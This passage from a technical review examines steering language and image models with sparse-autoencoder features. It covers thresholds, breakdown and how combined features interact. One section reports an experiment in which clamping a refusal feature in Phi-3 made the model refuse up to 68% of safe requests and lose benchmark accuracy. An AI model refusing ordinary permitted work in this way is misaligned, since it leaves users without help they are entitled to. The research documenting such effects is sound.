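In their work, features that changed colour, material and style came mostly from one block, while features that changed objects came mostly from another. Decoder directions from different blocks belong to different activations, so no straight line connects them. An experimenter could still lower one feature while raising the other, but those are two simultaneous edits, and the formulas for a single path don't apply.

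Goodfire's *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents* (2025) presents a tool for painting images with SDXL Turbo features. Users paint with groups of features that tend to be active together in an image, and can change the weights within a group. In one example, changing the weights makes a boat look less like a sailboat and more like a ship with large sails. This shifts activation between related features, and the picture shows a boat throughout.

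Groups of features were necessary because often no single feature represents a familiar object. One group produced a cat's head, but painting with only its strongest feature produced a different, odd-looking creature. A path between "cat" and "dog" might therefore need a group at each end, and the strongest feature with "cat" in its label could be a poor endpoint.

The effects of some features also depended on what was already in the picture. Adding a feature for hands on a distressed face put paws on a monkey's face and gave a Minecraft character block-shaped arms. The tool adds the same vector in both cases, so later layers must have combined it with the rest of the activation. This is good evidence that a feature can do more than overlay a fixed pattern on the image, although the examples were selected and not scored.

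In *Supervised sparse auto-encoders as unconstrained feature models for semantic composition*, El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) made cleaner exchanges by fixing each feature's meaning beforehand. They gave every concept, such as blond hair or sitting on horseback, its own block of ten numbers and trained a decoder to rebuild prompt embeddings from these blocks. Replacing the brown-hair block with the blond-hair block worked in all of the 50-plus images they inspected, including scenes never paired with blond hair and blue eyes in training. Other parts of the image sometimes changed too. The exchange replaces the whole block at once, so the results don't show what combining half of each block would produce.

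*Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) interpolated gradually using a different kind of dictionary, one made of named concepts. It translated a generator's activation into a vector c of concept values, edited one concept to get a second vector c', and moved between the two along (1−α)c + αc'. Pictures changed smoothly from α = 0 to α = 1. Beyond 1, hair or skin colour sometimes changed as well. The endpoints were two versions of the same picture, which is an easier case than two unrelated subjects.

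### From corn to screws and arches

*Playing with Vision Embeddings* (Jensen, 2026), an online demonstration from June 2026, is the closest match to a gradual path between two dictionary features. It uses a small, 22-million-parameter version of DINOv3, an image network that learns without labels or captions. The network turns any picture into an embedding of 384 numbers. Jensen trained an SAE with 12,288 features on these embeddings, then used slerp to move from the decoder direction for corn kernels to the one for screws, and from corn kernels to a triumphal arch.

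DINOv3 only reads pictures, so Jensen had to search for a picture that fits each point on the path:

1. An untrained transformer outputs a picture, which at first is meaningless.
2. DINOv3 calculates embeddings for crops and altered copies of that picture.
3. An optimiser works out which changes would bring these embeddings closer in direction to the target, and applies them. It also penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels, which suppresses noise.
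4. The procedure repeats until the match is good.

On the path from the corn to the arch, an arch slowly formed out of the corn. At the midpoint, where slerp gives the same direction as adding the two features, the picture was an arch built of corn kernels. After that, the corn faded into the arch itself.

Interpolating from corn to screws gave a different result. At 70% corn, the kernels had a silver sheen and traces of a spiral thread. At the midpoint, screws lay on top of corn. At 30% corn, ordinary screws lay beside orange, corn-like ones. The earlier pair of features fused, while corn and screws ended up side by side, and neither result looks like a cross-fade. Most other pairs that Jensen added fell between these two outcomes.

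Nobody predicted which pairs of features would fuse and which would appear side by side. In an earlier draft, Jensen suggests that some features may describe textures and others structures, or that features which never occur together may merge oddly. An experimenter could test the first idea by sorting features into textures and structures, predicting that a texture and a structure will fuse while two structures will appear side by side, and then generating the pictures.

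The search itself may supply much of the coherence. A 384-number embedding leaves out most of a picture's detail, so many different pictures fit the same target, including noisy ones that mean nothing to a person. The penalty on noise and the structure of the transformer favour smoother, more natural-looking pictures. The crops may also favour pictures that fuse the two concepts. If corn filled the left half and an arch the right half, many crops would contain only one and match the target badly, whereas almost every crop of an arch made of corn contains both.

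Jensen raises this problem too, saying that with the generated pictures it is hard to tell "whether it's the instrument or the subject". Even pictures generated to match a real photograph reached a cosine similarity of only about 0.9 with it, and repeated searches for the same target gave visibly different results. Several pictures for each step would show whether the corn arch is typical.

The demonstration also differs slightly from steering, which changes an activation and then runs the later layers on the result. Here, no layers follow the embedding. The demonstration instead finds an input that would produce a mixed embedding, much as the pullback search in Llama looked for activations that would produce a chosen output.

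An experimenter could easily add the missing pixel baseline by cross-fading the corn picture and the arch picture, calculating the DINOv3 embedding of each step, and measuring how closely it matches the slerp path. A collage of the two pictures could be a second baseline. If the collage matched the midpoint as well as the corn arch did, the fusion would have come from the search and not from the features.

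### Reading an altered sentence embedding

Sentences can be edited in a similar way if a model can turn their embeddings back into text. In 2024, an experimenter trained an SAE on the embeddings of about 31 million English sentences and used GPT-4 to label the features. The experimenter then altered the embedding of a short passage about research into knowledge and software, and a decoder turned the result back into text.

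The simplest steering edit is addition. Another method clamps the chosen feature to a new value, which moves the embedding in exactly the same direction as addition and can differ only in how far. The experimenter hoped clamping would cause less interference, but if the text came out cleaner, it was probably because the embedding moved less or because of chance in the decoding.

A third method, called feature gradients, does change the direction. It starts from the result of addition, then adjusts the embedding e over several hundred steps to reduce

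‖f(e) − f*‖²

where f(e) is the embedding's sparse code and f* is the code the experimenter wants, with the chosen feature raised and the others unchanged. If adding a nautical direction also activates a feature for travel, the adjustment pushes that feature back down.

Adding a nautical feature replaced much of the original wording. Feature gradients kept more of it, turning "clearer thinkers and more prolific dreamers" into "better thinkers and more prolific swimmers". In the experimenter's experience, addition worked better for broad topics and styles, and feature gradients worked better for precise changes such as adding a word or number. A broad topic may need related features to rise too, and feature gradients would suppress them.

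The experimenter also added features for historical analysis, baking and nautical subjects together, which produced a sentence in which research on Atlantic shipwrecks led to "modern food and cake decorations". All three subjects appear, as anyone would expect from the labels. But the loss of the original subject, knowledge and software, could not have been predicted from them.

These examples are curated. The experimenter calls similar selections from the same work cherry-picked and says there was no rigorous comparison of the methods. All three nautical versions mention a "she" or "her" that the original passage lacks, and so does an edit with a feature for randomness. Because unrelated features share this side effect, it probably comes from the decoder.

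Feature gradients could be extended to a path between two features. At each step, the experimenter would set the targets for A and B to (1−t)a and t·b and hold every other feature at its original value. The path would usually bend, because the adjustment adds other directions to cancel unwanted activity. The 2024 experiment didn't try this and reports only single edits. The best available baseline would be to interpolate between two full sentence embeddings and decode the intermediate points.

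### What the generator contributes

A generator trained to produce plausible pictures can make almost any path look coherent. In the 2015 experiments on inverting activations, even when the second network received random feature values, its pictures had low contrast but still looked somewhat realistic.

Generators also draw familiar things when asked for unfamiliar ones. Ekin and Gandelsman couldn't steer from a five-fingered hand to a six-fingered one, because the generator drew five fingers even when the prompt asked for six. When Kamenetsky and colleagues added a beard to a picture of a woman, the result was a man, and a dog steered towards green looked like a cartoon. If the midpoint of a path is something rare in the generator's training data, the generator may draw the nearest common thing instead, producing a coherent picture that isn't intermediate between the endpoints.

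The tests of SAEdit, *D-Scope* and SDXL Turbo reuse the same random noise for every picture, which adds further stability. The noise largely fixes the layout, so neighbouring pictures resemble each other whatever the steering direction.

None of these studies compared a path between two dictionary features with a pixel cross-fade between the same end pictures. Such a comparison would need separate scores for realism, smoothness and content, because smoothness alone would favour the cross-fade, which changes each pixel by a constant amount per step. When noise and layout are fixed, a red dress and a blue dress line up almost perfectly, so a cross-fade between them may give a convincing purple dress. Corn and an arch would be a harder and more informative test, because blending pixels clearly fails only when shapes differ.

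*Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) compared steering with several SAE designs on 296 image pairs and found no clear difference between them. It compared the designs at equal visible distance from the original picture, so that none could score better merely by making weaker or stronger edits. This is also a good way to compare paths fairly.

An experimenter could separate the features' contribution from the generator's by interpolating in the same way between two random directions that match the features' lengths and the angle between them. People would then rate both paths without knowing which is which. If the random path looks just as realistic and smooth, those qualities come from the generator, and only the recognizable presence of A and B is evidence of the features' contribution.

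Another control would be to add some noise to each blended picture in the cross-fade and let the diffusion model remove it. This baseline also tends to produce plausible pictures but uses no dictionary, so a feature path would have to beat it to show that the features help.

The experimenter could also run each picture or decoded sentence back through the encoder and the SAE. If a point on the path sets both features to half strength, both should be active in the result. If only one is active, the picture is close to one end of the path instead of a blend of the two, even if it looks natural.

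## Sweeps of one feature's strength: thresholds, reversals and breakdown

A feature's effect may not be proportional to its strength. On a path between two decoder directions, feature A's coefficient falls from s to 0 as t goes from 0 to 1, while feature B's rises from 0 to s. The path combines two single-feature sweeps, with A's running backwards. If A has no visible effect below 0.6s, it will probably disappear from the output at about t = 0.4. If A's effect reverses partway through its sweep, it may also reverse at the corresponding point on the path. Separate sweeps show which irregularities to expect, but they don't fully determine what happens along the path because the two features can interact.

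### The steering grid

Experimenters usually check a feature's label by steering with that feature alone at one typical strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) argue in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* that this test is too narrow. They propose a grid that tests each steering coefficient on three kinds of direction: a single feature, several features added together, and random directions that distort the activation by the same amount.

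They tested small chat versions of Qwen (1.7 billion parameters), Gemma (2 billion) and Llama (8 billion). At every token, they added a decoder direction of length 1, multiplied by a coefficient c, to the residual stream at layer 19 or 20. The average activation on their prompts had a length of about 1,577 in Qwen, 772 in Gemma and 35 in Llama. Relative to the activation, a coefficient of 500 in Qwen is therefore about as strong as 10 in Llama.

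The chosen features affect how models answer open-ended questions about themselves, such as what fascinates them. Each model answers these questions in a narrow vocabulary, which in Qwen comes from the philosophy of mind. For comparison, the experimenters also asked the models for a tomato soup recipe, an explanation of a car engine and instructions for changing a flat tyre.

### A disclaimer feature that removes disclaimers

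One Qwen feature was labeled "AI self-disclaimer" because the texts that activated it most often began with the model saying that it had no personal thoughts or emotions. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen asked eight questions such as "Are you sentient?" and generated 12 answers to each at every coefficient.

| Coefficient | Answers with a disclaimer | Answers flagged by a loop-and-length detector | Lexical diversity (unsteered = 1) | Intact answers |
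|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1000 | 3.1% | 10.4% | 0.58 | 29.2% |
| −500 | 72.9% | 0% | 0.94 | 89.6% |
| 0 | 87.5% | 0% | 1.00 | 92.7% |
| +500 | 34.4% | 0% | 0.46 | 12.5% |
| +1000 | 0% | 2.1% | 0.16 | 0% |

Lexical diversity is the number of distinct words in an answer divided by its total number of words, and is compared here with that of unsteered answers to the same questions. An answer is intact if it repeats no five-word sequence and its lexical diversity, before that comparison, is at least 0.60.

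The disclaimer rate fell with both positive and negative coefficients, although the label suggests that a positive one should raise it. At +500, the model often replaced the disclaimer with a contemplative voice, in one case writing "I am deep in contemplation and introspection". At +1000, it repeated the same vocabulary in loops. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that disclaimers and contemplation are effects of one direction at different strengths, and that the label describes only the first. Hewitt reports a more extreme case, in which one trained vector steers for four different tasks at four different coefficients.

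The new voice was fully coherent in only 12 of the 96 answers at +500, and most of the others drifted into repeating phrases. The loss of disclaimers is clear, but the evidence for a second coherent behaviour is weaker.

Suppose an experimenter interpolates from this feature at +1000 to another feature that has no effect on disclaimers. If the two don't interact, the answers would be looping text without disclaimers at the start, about a third would have disclaimers at the midpoint, and 87.5% would have them at the end. Disclaimers would become more common as the experimenter removed the "disclaimer" feature, the opposite of what one would expect from its label.

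For comparison, when another Qwen feature with a label about humans creating art was steered, the share of answers containing philosophical vocabulary rose from 0% at −1000 to 50% without steering and 98.6% at +500, and was 91.7% at +1000. On a path that began at +1000, this effect would barely change over the first half, which could look like a plateau even though the feature had only reached its maximum effect. For a feature labelled "metaphysical questions", the share was about 50% both without steering and at +500, but 1.4% at +1000. Because 88.9% of the answers at +1000 were word loops or jumbled tokens, this drop is weak evidence of another reversal.

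Gemma gave a cleaner example when the experimenters subtracted its feature for disclaimers and comparisons with humans. Between c = 0 and c = −200, the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 97.2% to 61.1%, and the share in which the model spoke as "we" unexpectedly rose from 5.6% to 100%. Lexical diversity stayed at 0.98 of its unsteered value, and 88.9% of the answers were intact. But most answers at −200 still contained a disclaimer, so the model seems to have changed how it referred to itself more than it replaced one behaviour with another.

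The Gemma change also happened at negative coefficients, which a path between two decoder directions doesn't use. A path that trades activation values does subtract feature A, but only until its activation reaches zero, and −200 may go well past that point.

### Broken text that passes the usual checks

The detector in the table flags an answer if it has fewer than 20 characters, repeats a word at least six times in a row, or contains a run of at least 21 identical characters. It misses text that repeats whole phrases. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen added three Qwen features together at +500, it flagged none of the practical answers, although lexical diversity had fallen to 35% of its unsteered value and no answer was intact.

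Diversity also misses some kinds of breakdown. When the experimenters subtracted the same three features at −1000, diversity was almost normal, at 0.95, but the detector flagged 30.6% of the answers. A string of random words would also score high on diversity. Nobody has calibrated the cut-off for an intact answer against human ratings.

Perplexity can make broken text look better than coherent text, because recycled phrases are easier to predict than a real change of voice. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured the unsteered model's average surprise per token, which is the logarithm of perplexity. It was 6.8 times its usual value for the disclaimer feature at +500, but only about 1.3 times for another feature whose output was little more than single words separated by commas. This is another reason to doubt that the lower perplexity of Sahoo and Shenk's mixtures of film directors means they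 were more fluent.

A 0% degeneration rate from a loop detector is therefore weak evidence that outputs from the middle of a path are coherent. Experimenters should also compare the lexical diversity of steered and unsteered answers to the same prompts, and have people read a sample.

### Searching for more reversals

To look for more features like the disclaimer one, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested the 50 features most closely tied to Qwen's philosophical answers, generating 12,000 texts. Before the run, they set the criteria for counting a feature as switching to a new behaviour. At some coefficient, the share of answers containing the feature's characteristic words had to be at least 30 percentage points below its peak, the detector had to flag under 10% of the answers, and the average surprise had to be less than twice its unsteered value.

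The rule classed 38 features as steady or flat, 11 as breaking down, and only one, the feature with the comma-separated words, as a switch. The disclaimer feature did not qualify as a switch, partly because its characteristic words became more common at +500 and partly because its new voice was too surprising.

A second search ranked the results by how far the nouns in the text had shifted. Two reviewers checked each of the top ten, and every reviewer judged the text degenerate, though they had been told to reject by default. The art feature was among these ten, so its smooth rise may also include repetitive text.

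These results don't show that reversals are rare. In Qwen, any steering strong enough to change the model's voice had already made the text repetitive, so there was little coherent text to search for reversals. Gemma and Llama stay coherent at strengths that do change their answers, but Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen didn't run the 50-feature search on them. It is still unknown how often reversals would occur along a path between two features.

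### Suppressing three features at once

To test whether features with safe individual sweeps are also safe in combination, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen subtracted three Qwen features labelled philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimers and wonder. The features' directions were close to perpendicular, with cosine similarities of −0.02, 0.11 and 0.24. At c = −500, subtracting any one of the three left the recipe, engine explanation and tyre instructions intact.

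Subtracting all three features kept the recipe's layout but replaced much of its content with invented codes, under the heading "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY". The engine explanation kept repeating "high-pressure". The experimenters suggest that the model can make up for one missing feature with the other two, but needs at least some of them to fill a text with sensible content.

A simpler explanation is that the three pushes add up to a larger one, of length 955 instead of 500. A test of this explanation used 50 random directions at c = −1000, which distorted the activation by nearly the same amount. A search for placeholder codes flagged 7 of 72 answers from the joint suppression and 6 of 2,400 from the random directions. At least five of those six were false alarms, such as ordinary abbreviations in brackets. Five other sets of three features, with the same combined length but no special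 link to philosophical answers, produced no placeholder codes in 360 answers.

The codes therefore seem specific to the original three features, but the overall damage does not. The random directions reduced lexical diversity to 65% of its unsteered value, compared with 56% for the joint suppression. The loop detector flagged 8.3% to 54.2% of answers from the five unrelated sets, but only 4.2% from the original set.

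The evidence from the other models is also mixed. In Gemma, the detector flagged 58.3% of practical answers when three features were added at +200, compared with none for one feature at that coefficient and 1.7% for random directions of the same total length. In Llama, subtracting three features at −10 cut diversity to 0.30, but subtracting one feature with the same total length cut it to 0.27. Random directions of that length left it at 0.90. The greater total length therefore explains the joint effect in Llama, although feature directions still did more damage than random ones.

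Coefficients that are safe for A and B separately may not be safe together. A mixture of features may also make the output incoherent even if random vectors of the same length don't.

### Thresholds and the usable range

The Llama feature for describing what AI can do shows a threshold effect. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found none of its characteristic vocabulary in the practical answers at coefficients up to +5, but at +10 it appeared in 50% to 80% of them, depending on the prompt. The text stayed varied and mostly intact. On a path with s = 10, this feature would clearly affect a recipe at its own end but probably not at the midpoint.

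Too much strength causes breakdown. In 2024, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social biases and political ideologies. They found a range of strengths, the same for all 29 features, outside which the model's accuracy on a knowledge test fell. They called this range the "sweet spot". Steering also had off-target effects, and a feature often did something different from what the texts that activated it most would suggest.

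In newer measurements, the range appears to depend more on the feature and the prompt. In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) tried to recreate Golden Gate Claude with an Eiffel Tower feature in Llama 3.1 8B. Weak steering had no visible effect, and strong steering produced text such as "E E E E E". The best coefficient was about half the typical length of an activation at the steered layer, or twice the feature's highest natural value, and only a narrow range around it worked.

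The band also differed between prompts. When asked who it was, the model described itself as a large metal structure at a coefficient of 8 and wrote gibberish at 11. When asked for business ideas, it clearly mentioned the Eiffel Tower at 11 but not at 8. Coefficients above 20 almost always produced gibberish. Anthropic had steered Sonnet at five to ten times the natural maximum, which would be about 25 to 50 here, and Louapre couldn't explain why Sonnet tolerated so much stronger steering.

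Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's results show a similar limit. The table gives lexical diversity, relative to unsteered text, for one feature in each model. The weaker steering strength was 26% to 32% of the average activation length, and the stronger was 51% to 63%.

| Feature | Weaker, subtracted | Weaker, added | Stronger, subtracted | Stronger, added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, disclaimers | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
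| Gemma, disclaimers | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Llama, AI capabilities | 0.80 | 1.09 | 0.27 | 0.79 |

The prompts differ between rows, so the models aren't strictly comparable. Still, no single percentage is safe in every case, and the limit for adding a feature can differ from the limit for subtracting it. Even within Qwen, the philosophy-of-mind feature at +500 kept diversity at 0.92 on practical prompts, whereas the disclaimer feature at +500 halved diversity on questions about the model itself. An experimenter has to measure or predict the right coefficient for each feature separately.

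A narrow range of working coefficients is a serious problem for a straight path between features A and B. Suppose both behave like the Eiffel Tower feature on the question about the model's identity, and 8 is close to the lowest coefficient that works. With s = 8, each feature has a coefficient of only 4 at the midpoint, so the model may behave as if unsteered. Raising both to 8 at the midpoint requires s = 16, which is well into the range that produces gibberish at the ends of the path. If the two directions are perpendicular, slerp reduces the required s to 11.3, still just above the coefficient that produced gibberish.

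The experimenter could instead raise the total strength only in the middle, so that both features reach 8 there and neither exceeds 8 anywhere. The combined push would have a length of 11.3 at the midpoint. The joint results in Gemma and Llama suggest that the text might break down there, but this depends on whether breakdown comes from the strength of one feature or from the size of the whole push.

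### What a stronger feature costs

Steering with a feature can have a steady effect on the intended behaviour while damaging unrelated abilities. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) steered Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. They found a feature that was active when the model refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, and clamped it to 10 or 12 at layer 6. They compared this with an instruction in the prompt to consider safety.

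| Method | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | Knowledge (MMLU) | Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | Arithmetic (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 65.0% | 82.5% |
| Safety instruction | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 83.5% |
| Feature clamped to 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 60.1% | 70.0% |
| Feature clamped to 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 53.8% | 35.6% |

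The first two columns come from WildGuard, a set of requests that includes attempts to trick a model. Refusals of both safe and unsafe requests rose steadily with the clamp value, but benchmark scores fell much faster at the highest values. Increasing the clamp from 10 to 12 raised refusals of unsafe requests by about 5 percentage points and lowered the arithmetic score by 34. The model never refused a benchmark question, so refusals don't explain the lower scores. The SAE's reconstruction error doesn't explain them either, because O'Brien and colleagues added it back.

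They also observed that text mostly began to change only when they clamped the feature above 10. On a path towards this feature at 12, its value at the midpoint would be 6, which would probably have little effect. Refusals would be concentrated near the end of the path, along with most of the lost accuracy, so averaging the benchmark scores at the two ends would underestimate performance in the middle.

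Louapre's newer tests measured how much steering degraded everyday answers, rather than benchmark accuracy. A language model scored 400 answers from 0 to 2 on whether they mentioned the Eiffel Tower, followed the instruction and read fluently. At the best steering coefficient, the average scores were 1.03, 1.35 and 0.78, respectively. Prompting the unsteered model to mention the tower gave a fluency score of 1.55.

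Louapre combined the three scores for each answer using the harmonic mean, which is zero if any score is zero. Steering averaged 0.44 on this measure and prompting averaged 1.67. If every steered answer had received steering's average on each of the three scores, steering would have reached about 1.0. The actual figure is lower because many answers failed on at least one score.

Clamping the feature produced more mentions of the tower than adding its direction did, without lowering the other scores. Lowering the sampling temperature, which makes the model choose likelier words, and penalizing repeated words made the text more fluent. These settings are worth keeping fixed along an interpolation path, since a repetition penalty could hide a breakdown caused by steering.

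### Dictionary features against other steering directions

These difficulties make it unclear whether dictionary features are good endpoints at all. AxBench (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of steering two Gemma models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. SAE features were among the least effective methods, scoring about 0.2 out of 2 on the same combined score, while prompting scored about 0.9. Louapre got a better score with features, but that test used a different model and a single concept, and prompting still did better, so it doesn't overturn the AxBench result.

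One reply is that experimenters had chosen the wrong features. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish how well a feature describes the input from how strongly it affects the output. Few features score high on both, so a feature chosen by the texts that activate it often steers poorly. They argue that features steer well if experimenters choose them for their effect on the output.

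In May 2026, researchers writing in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread presented ten groups of three to five features with similar descriptions, where only one feature in each group had a steering effect on a given prompt. For the colour of a sapphire, for example, three features all appeared to be related to blue. The researchers picked these groups to show that similar labels can mislead, so the examples don't show how common the problem is. But an experimenter who chose an interpolation endpoint by its label could easily pick a feature that has no effect, and wrongly conclude that the concept at the other end dominates.

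The more recent challenge comes from neurons, the units inside a model's feedforward blocks. When a neuron activates, it adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. An experimenter can steer with that vector just as with a decoder direction. In November 2026, researchers in Anthropic's Fellows programme selected neurons in open models by what activated them and what they contributed to the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that steering with these neurons worked about as well as trained methods, without extra training or labelled examples.

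The traditional objection is that one neuron responds to many unrelated things. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) answers it by looking at what neurons add instead of what activates them. For example, one Llama neuron is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John, and it adds "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes neurons as sparse, easy to describe and predictable, but its predictions are about when neurons activate, not what steering with them will do.

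This weakens the case for dictionary features as endpoints. If a neuron for the concept exists and steers just as well, the experimenter doesn't need to train an SAE. Neurons are also the same for everyone who uses the model, whereas two dictionaries may divide a concept differently. But models often spread a specific fact over many neurons, so a subject as narrow as the Golden Gate Bridge may have a dictionary feature but no neuron of its own.

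AxBench measures how well a method produces one concept, so a direction could score highly and still be a poor endpoint for interpolation because it has a narrow usable range or a sharp threshold. Neurons could have the same problems, because steering with one also adds a fixed vector that later layers process non-linearly. The best endpoint for interpolation is one whose effect grows steadily over a wide range of strengths while the text stays coherent, and finding it requires a sweep of each candidate feature or neuron.

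## Combining features: does the whole follow from the parts?

Between the ends of an interpolation path, both features are present at partial strength, so predicting the output there means predicting their joint effect, ideally from the effect of each one alone. Hardly anyone has measured joint effects along a path, but several groups have measured them for large numbers of feature combinations. Their results are the closest large-scale evidence on how predictable a path should be.

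### Additive and pairwise forecasts

Suppose an experimenter measures a logit difference in four runs and gets these results:

| Features added | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| A | 3 |
| B | 2 |
| A and B | 7 |

Alone, A adds 2 and B adds 1. The additive forecast for both together is therefore 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. The actual value is 7, and the gap of 3 is the interaction, which the second-order αβ term approximates. A pairwise forecast adds a correction I_ij for every pair of features in the set S:

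m(S) ≈ m(none) + Σ_i e_i + Σ_{i<j} I_ij

Here e_i is the effect of feature i. With two features, the pairwise forecast always matches the result, because the experimenter uses the fourth run to calculate it. With three or more, it can predict combinations that haven't been run. If a feature C adds 1 and doesn't interact with A or B, the forecast for all three is 8, which a new run can test. Sixteen features have 65,536 possible combinations. An additive forecast describes them with 17 numbers and a pairwise forecast with 137.

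An experimenter can get the numbers for an additive forecast by testing each feature alone, or by choosing the numbers that best fit a sample of combinations. Fitting makes additivity look better. In the example, the best-fitting additive forecast gives 0.25, 3.75, 2.75 and 6.25. It misses every result by 0.75, whereas the forecast from testing each feature alone misses one result by 3. The fitted forecast leaves only 11% of the variance among the four results unexplained.

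### Removing features that are already active

*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) used fitted forecasts, so its results measure how well an additive formula can describe many combinations of features. This is easier than predicting those combinations from tests of single features.

For each prompt, they took the 16 features with the highest activation values at one layer and token. They then removed random subsets of these features and kept the rest of the activation fixed, including the part that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. If S is the set of features they kept, the new activation is

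h(S) = h − Σ_{i not in S} f_i(x)·d_i

They measured the output for each S and defined the SAE Additivity Residual (SAR) as

SAR_r = (mean squared error of the best forecast of order r) / (variance of the output across subsets)

An additive forecast has order 1 and a pairwise forecast has order 2. The residual of an order-r forecast, SAR_r, is 0 if the forecast is perfect and 1 if it is no better than always guessing the average. If each feature is kept independently with the same probability, SAR_r is exactly the share of variance that comes from interactions among more than r features.

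The main experiments covered six behaviours in Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B, including copying a name, matching a verb to its subject and recalling a fact. Ma and colleagues measured logits, so the softmax's nonlinearity did not affect the results. For each prompt, they fitted the forecasts to 256 subsets and tested them on another 128.

The median additive residual ranged from 0.015 to 0.082 across the 18 combinations of model and behaviour, so additive forecasts explained at least 91% of the variance in a typical prompt. They also put the subsets in nearly the right order. Rank fidelity, the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs, averaged 0.978 for additive forecasts and 0.996 for pairwise ones. Replacing the 120 pair terms with 120 random three-feature terms gave worse forecasts in all 18 cases, so the pairwise gain didn't come merely from having more numbers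 to fit. Pair terms explained 87% of what the additive forecast missed for verb agreement in Mistral, but only 28% for comparing numbers in Gemma.

Ma and colleagues tested whether dictionary features are special in this respect by rotating the same 16 contributions within the space they span, which gave 16 different pieces with the same sum. Random subsets of these pieces gave activations with the same average and spread as random subsets of the features. Dictionary features had a lower additive residual in all 18 cases. For verb agreement in Mistral, the residual was 0.022 for features and 0.120 for rotated pieces, but for comparing numbers in the same model, the two were nearly equal, at 0.065 and 0.066.

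Part of this advantage may come from testing only two strengths. Suppose one feature causes the entire effect and has a sharp threshold. The experiment either keeps or removes the feature, so there are only two outputs, and an additive forecast fits any two outputs exactly. Rotation spreads the feature over several pieces. Keeping only some of them leaves the feature at an intermediate strength, so the threshold appears as an interaction between pieces. The rotation test therefore shows that switching dictionary features on and off has comparatively predictable effects, but not that the network responds linearly to their strength.

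The additive residual also depends on the layer. For recalled facts in Mistral, it fell from 0.27 at layer 8 to 0.06 at layer 24. It fell between early and late layers in eight of nine such comparisons; the exception was copying in Llama, where it rose from 0.20 to 0.26. The rotated pieces showed a similar trend. The trend is probably due to fewer layers remaining to create interactions. Steering late in the network is therefore probably better for a predictable path, but it also leaves fewer layers to turn a mixture into an intermediate idea.

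A dictionary's reconstruction error is a poor predictor of whether its features' effects add. Across six autoencoders for one layer of Gemma-3 1B, it had almost no correlation with how often additive forecasts got the direction of a change wrong. The additive residual correlated with that error rate at 0.27 to 0.43.

### Adding sixteen features at once

Additivity among features that are active on the same prompt may not carry over to steering, because steering can create combinations that never occur in ordinary text. Ma and colleagues tested this in Llama-3.1 8B with 16 published features. An earlier method, CorrSteer, selected them because their activation correlated with correct answers on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question.

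They steered with 1,024 random combinations of the 16 features, with each feature at its published coefficient, and recorded the model's accuracy on 100 questions from each of 14 subjects. They fitted the forecasts to half of the combinations and tested them on the other half. The last row of the table gives average accuracy over all 1,400 questions, and the other rows give accuracy for a selection of the subjects.

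| Subject | Residual, additive | Residual, pairwise | Rank fidelity, additive | Rank fidelity, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 0.224 | 0.187 | 0.873 | 0.869 |
| History | 0.695 | 0.426 | 0.572 | 0.764 |
| Chemistry | 0.918 | 0.565 | 0.317 | 0.713 |
| Law | 0.769 | 0.928 | 0.506 | 0.416 |
| Physics | 0.907 | 0.942 | 0.313 | 0.367 |
| All 14 subjects | 0.642 | 0.389 | 0.587 | 0.779 |

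The additive forecast left 64% of the variance in overall accuracy unexplained, and the pairwise forecast left 39%. That 39% comes from interactions among three or more features and from errors in fitting 137 coefficients to 512 combinations. A perfectly fitted pairwise forecast would never be worse than an additive one, but fitting errors made it worse in five of the 14 subjects. In law, the pairwise forecast was little better than predicting the average every time. In engineering, the effects were already fairly additive, so pair terms could add little.

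These residuals are roughly ten times those for active features, but the two experiments differ in several ways. Accuracy depends only on which answer has the highest logit. Even if the features' effects on the logits add up exactly, a small change in the logits can flip the model's answer to a question where two answers are nearly tied and leave its answer to another question unchanged. A test on logits could therefore have found much smaller interactions. The residual is also a share of the variation in accuracy, so it would be the same whether the combinations differed in accuracy by one percentage point or by twenty.

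The 16 features are also in 16 different layers, from layer 12 to layer 30. A push at layer 12 changes the activation that every later push acts on, which gives the features more chances to interact. As with features from different blocks of SDXL Turbo, no straight path connects any two of them.

A path between two features should be easier to predict than a combination of 16, because interactions between features are likely to be a smaller problem. In a smaller run of the same steering test, the additive residual was 0.26 with six features, 0.50 with eight and 0.79 with twenty. The rise wasn't steady, and it depends on which features the experimenters add next, so we can't reliably extrapolate to two.

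### Trained vectors that break additivity

Ma and colleagues measured typical combinations. In November 2026, Hewitt instead searched for exceptions. Both of Hewitt's experiments used steering vectors trained by gradient descent, rather than averaged activations or decoder directions. The training repeatedly adjusts a vector to make the desired responses more likely, while a penalty based on KL divergence limits how much the model's output probabilities change.

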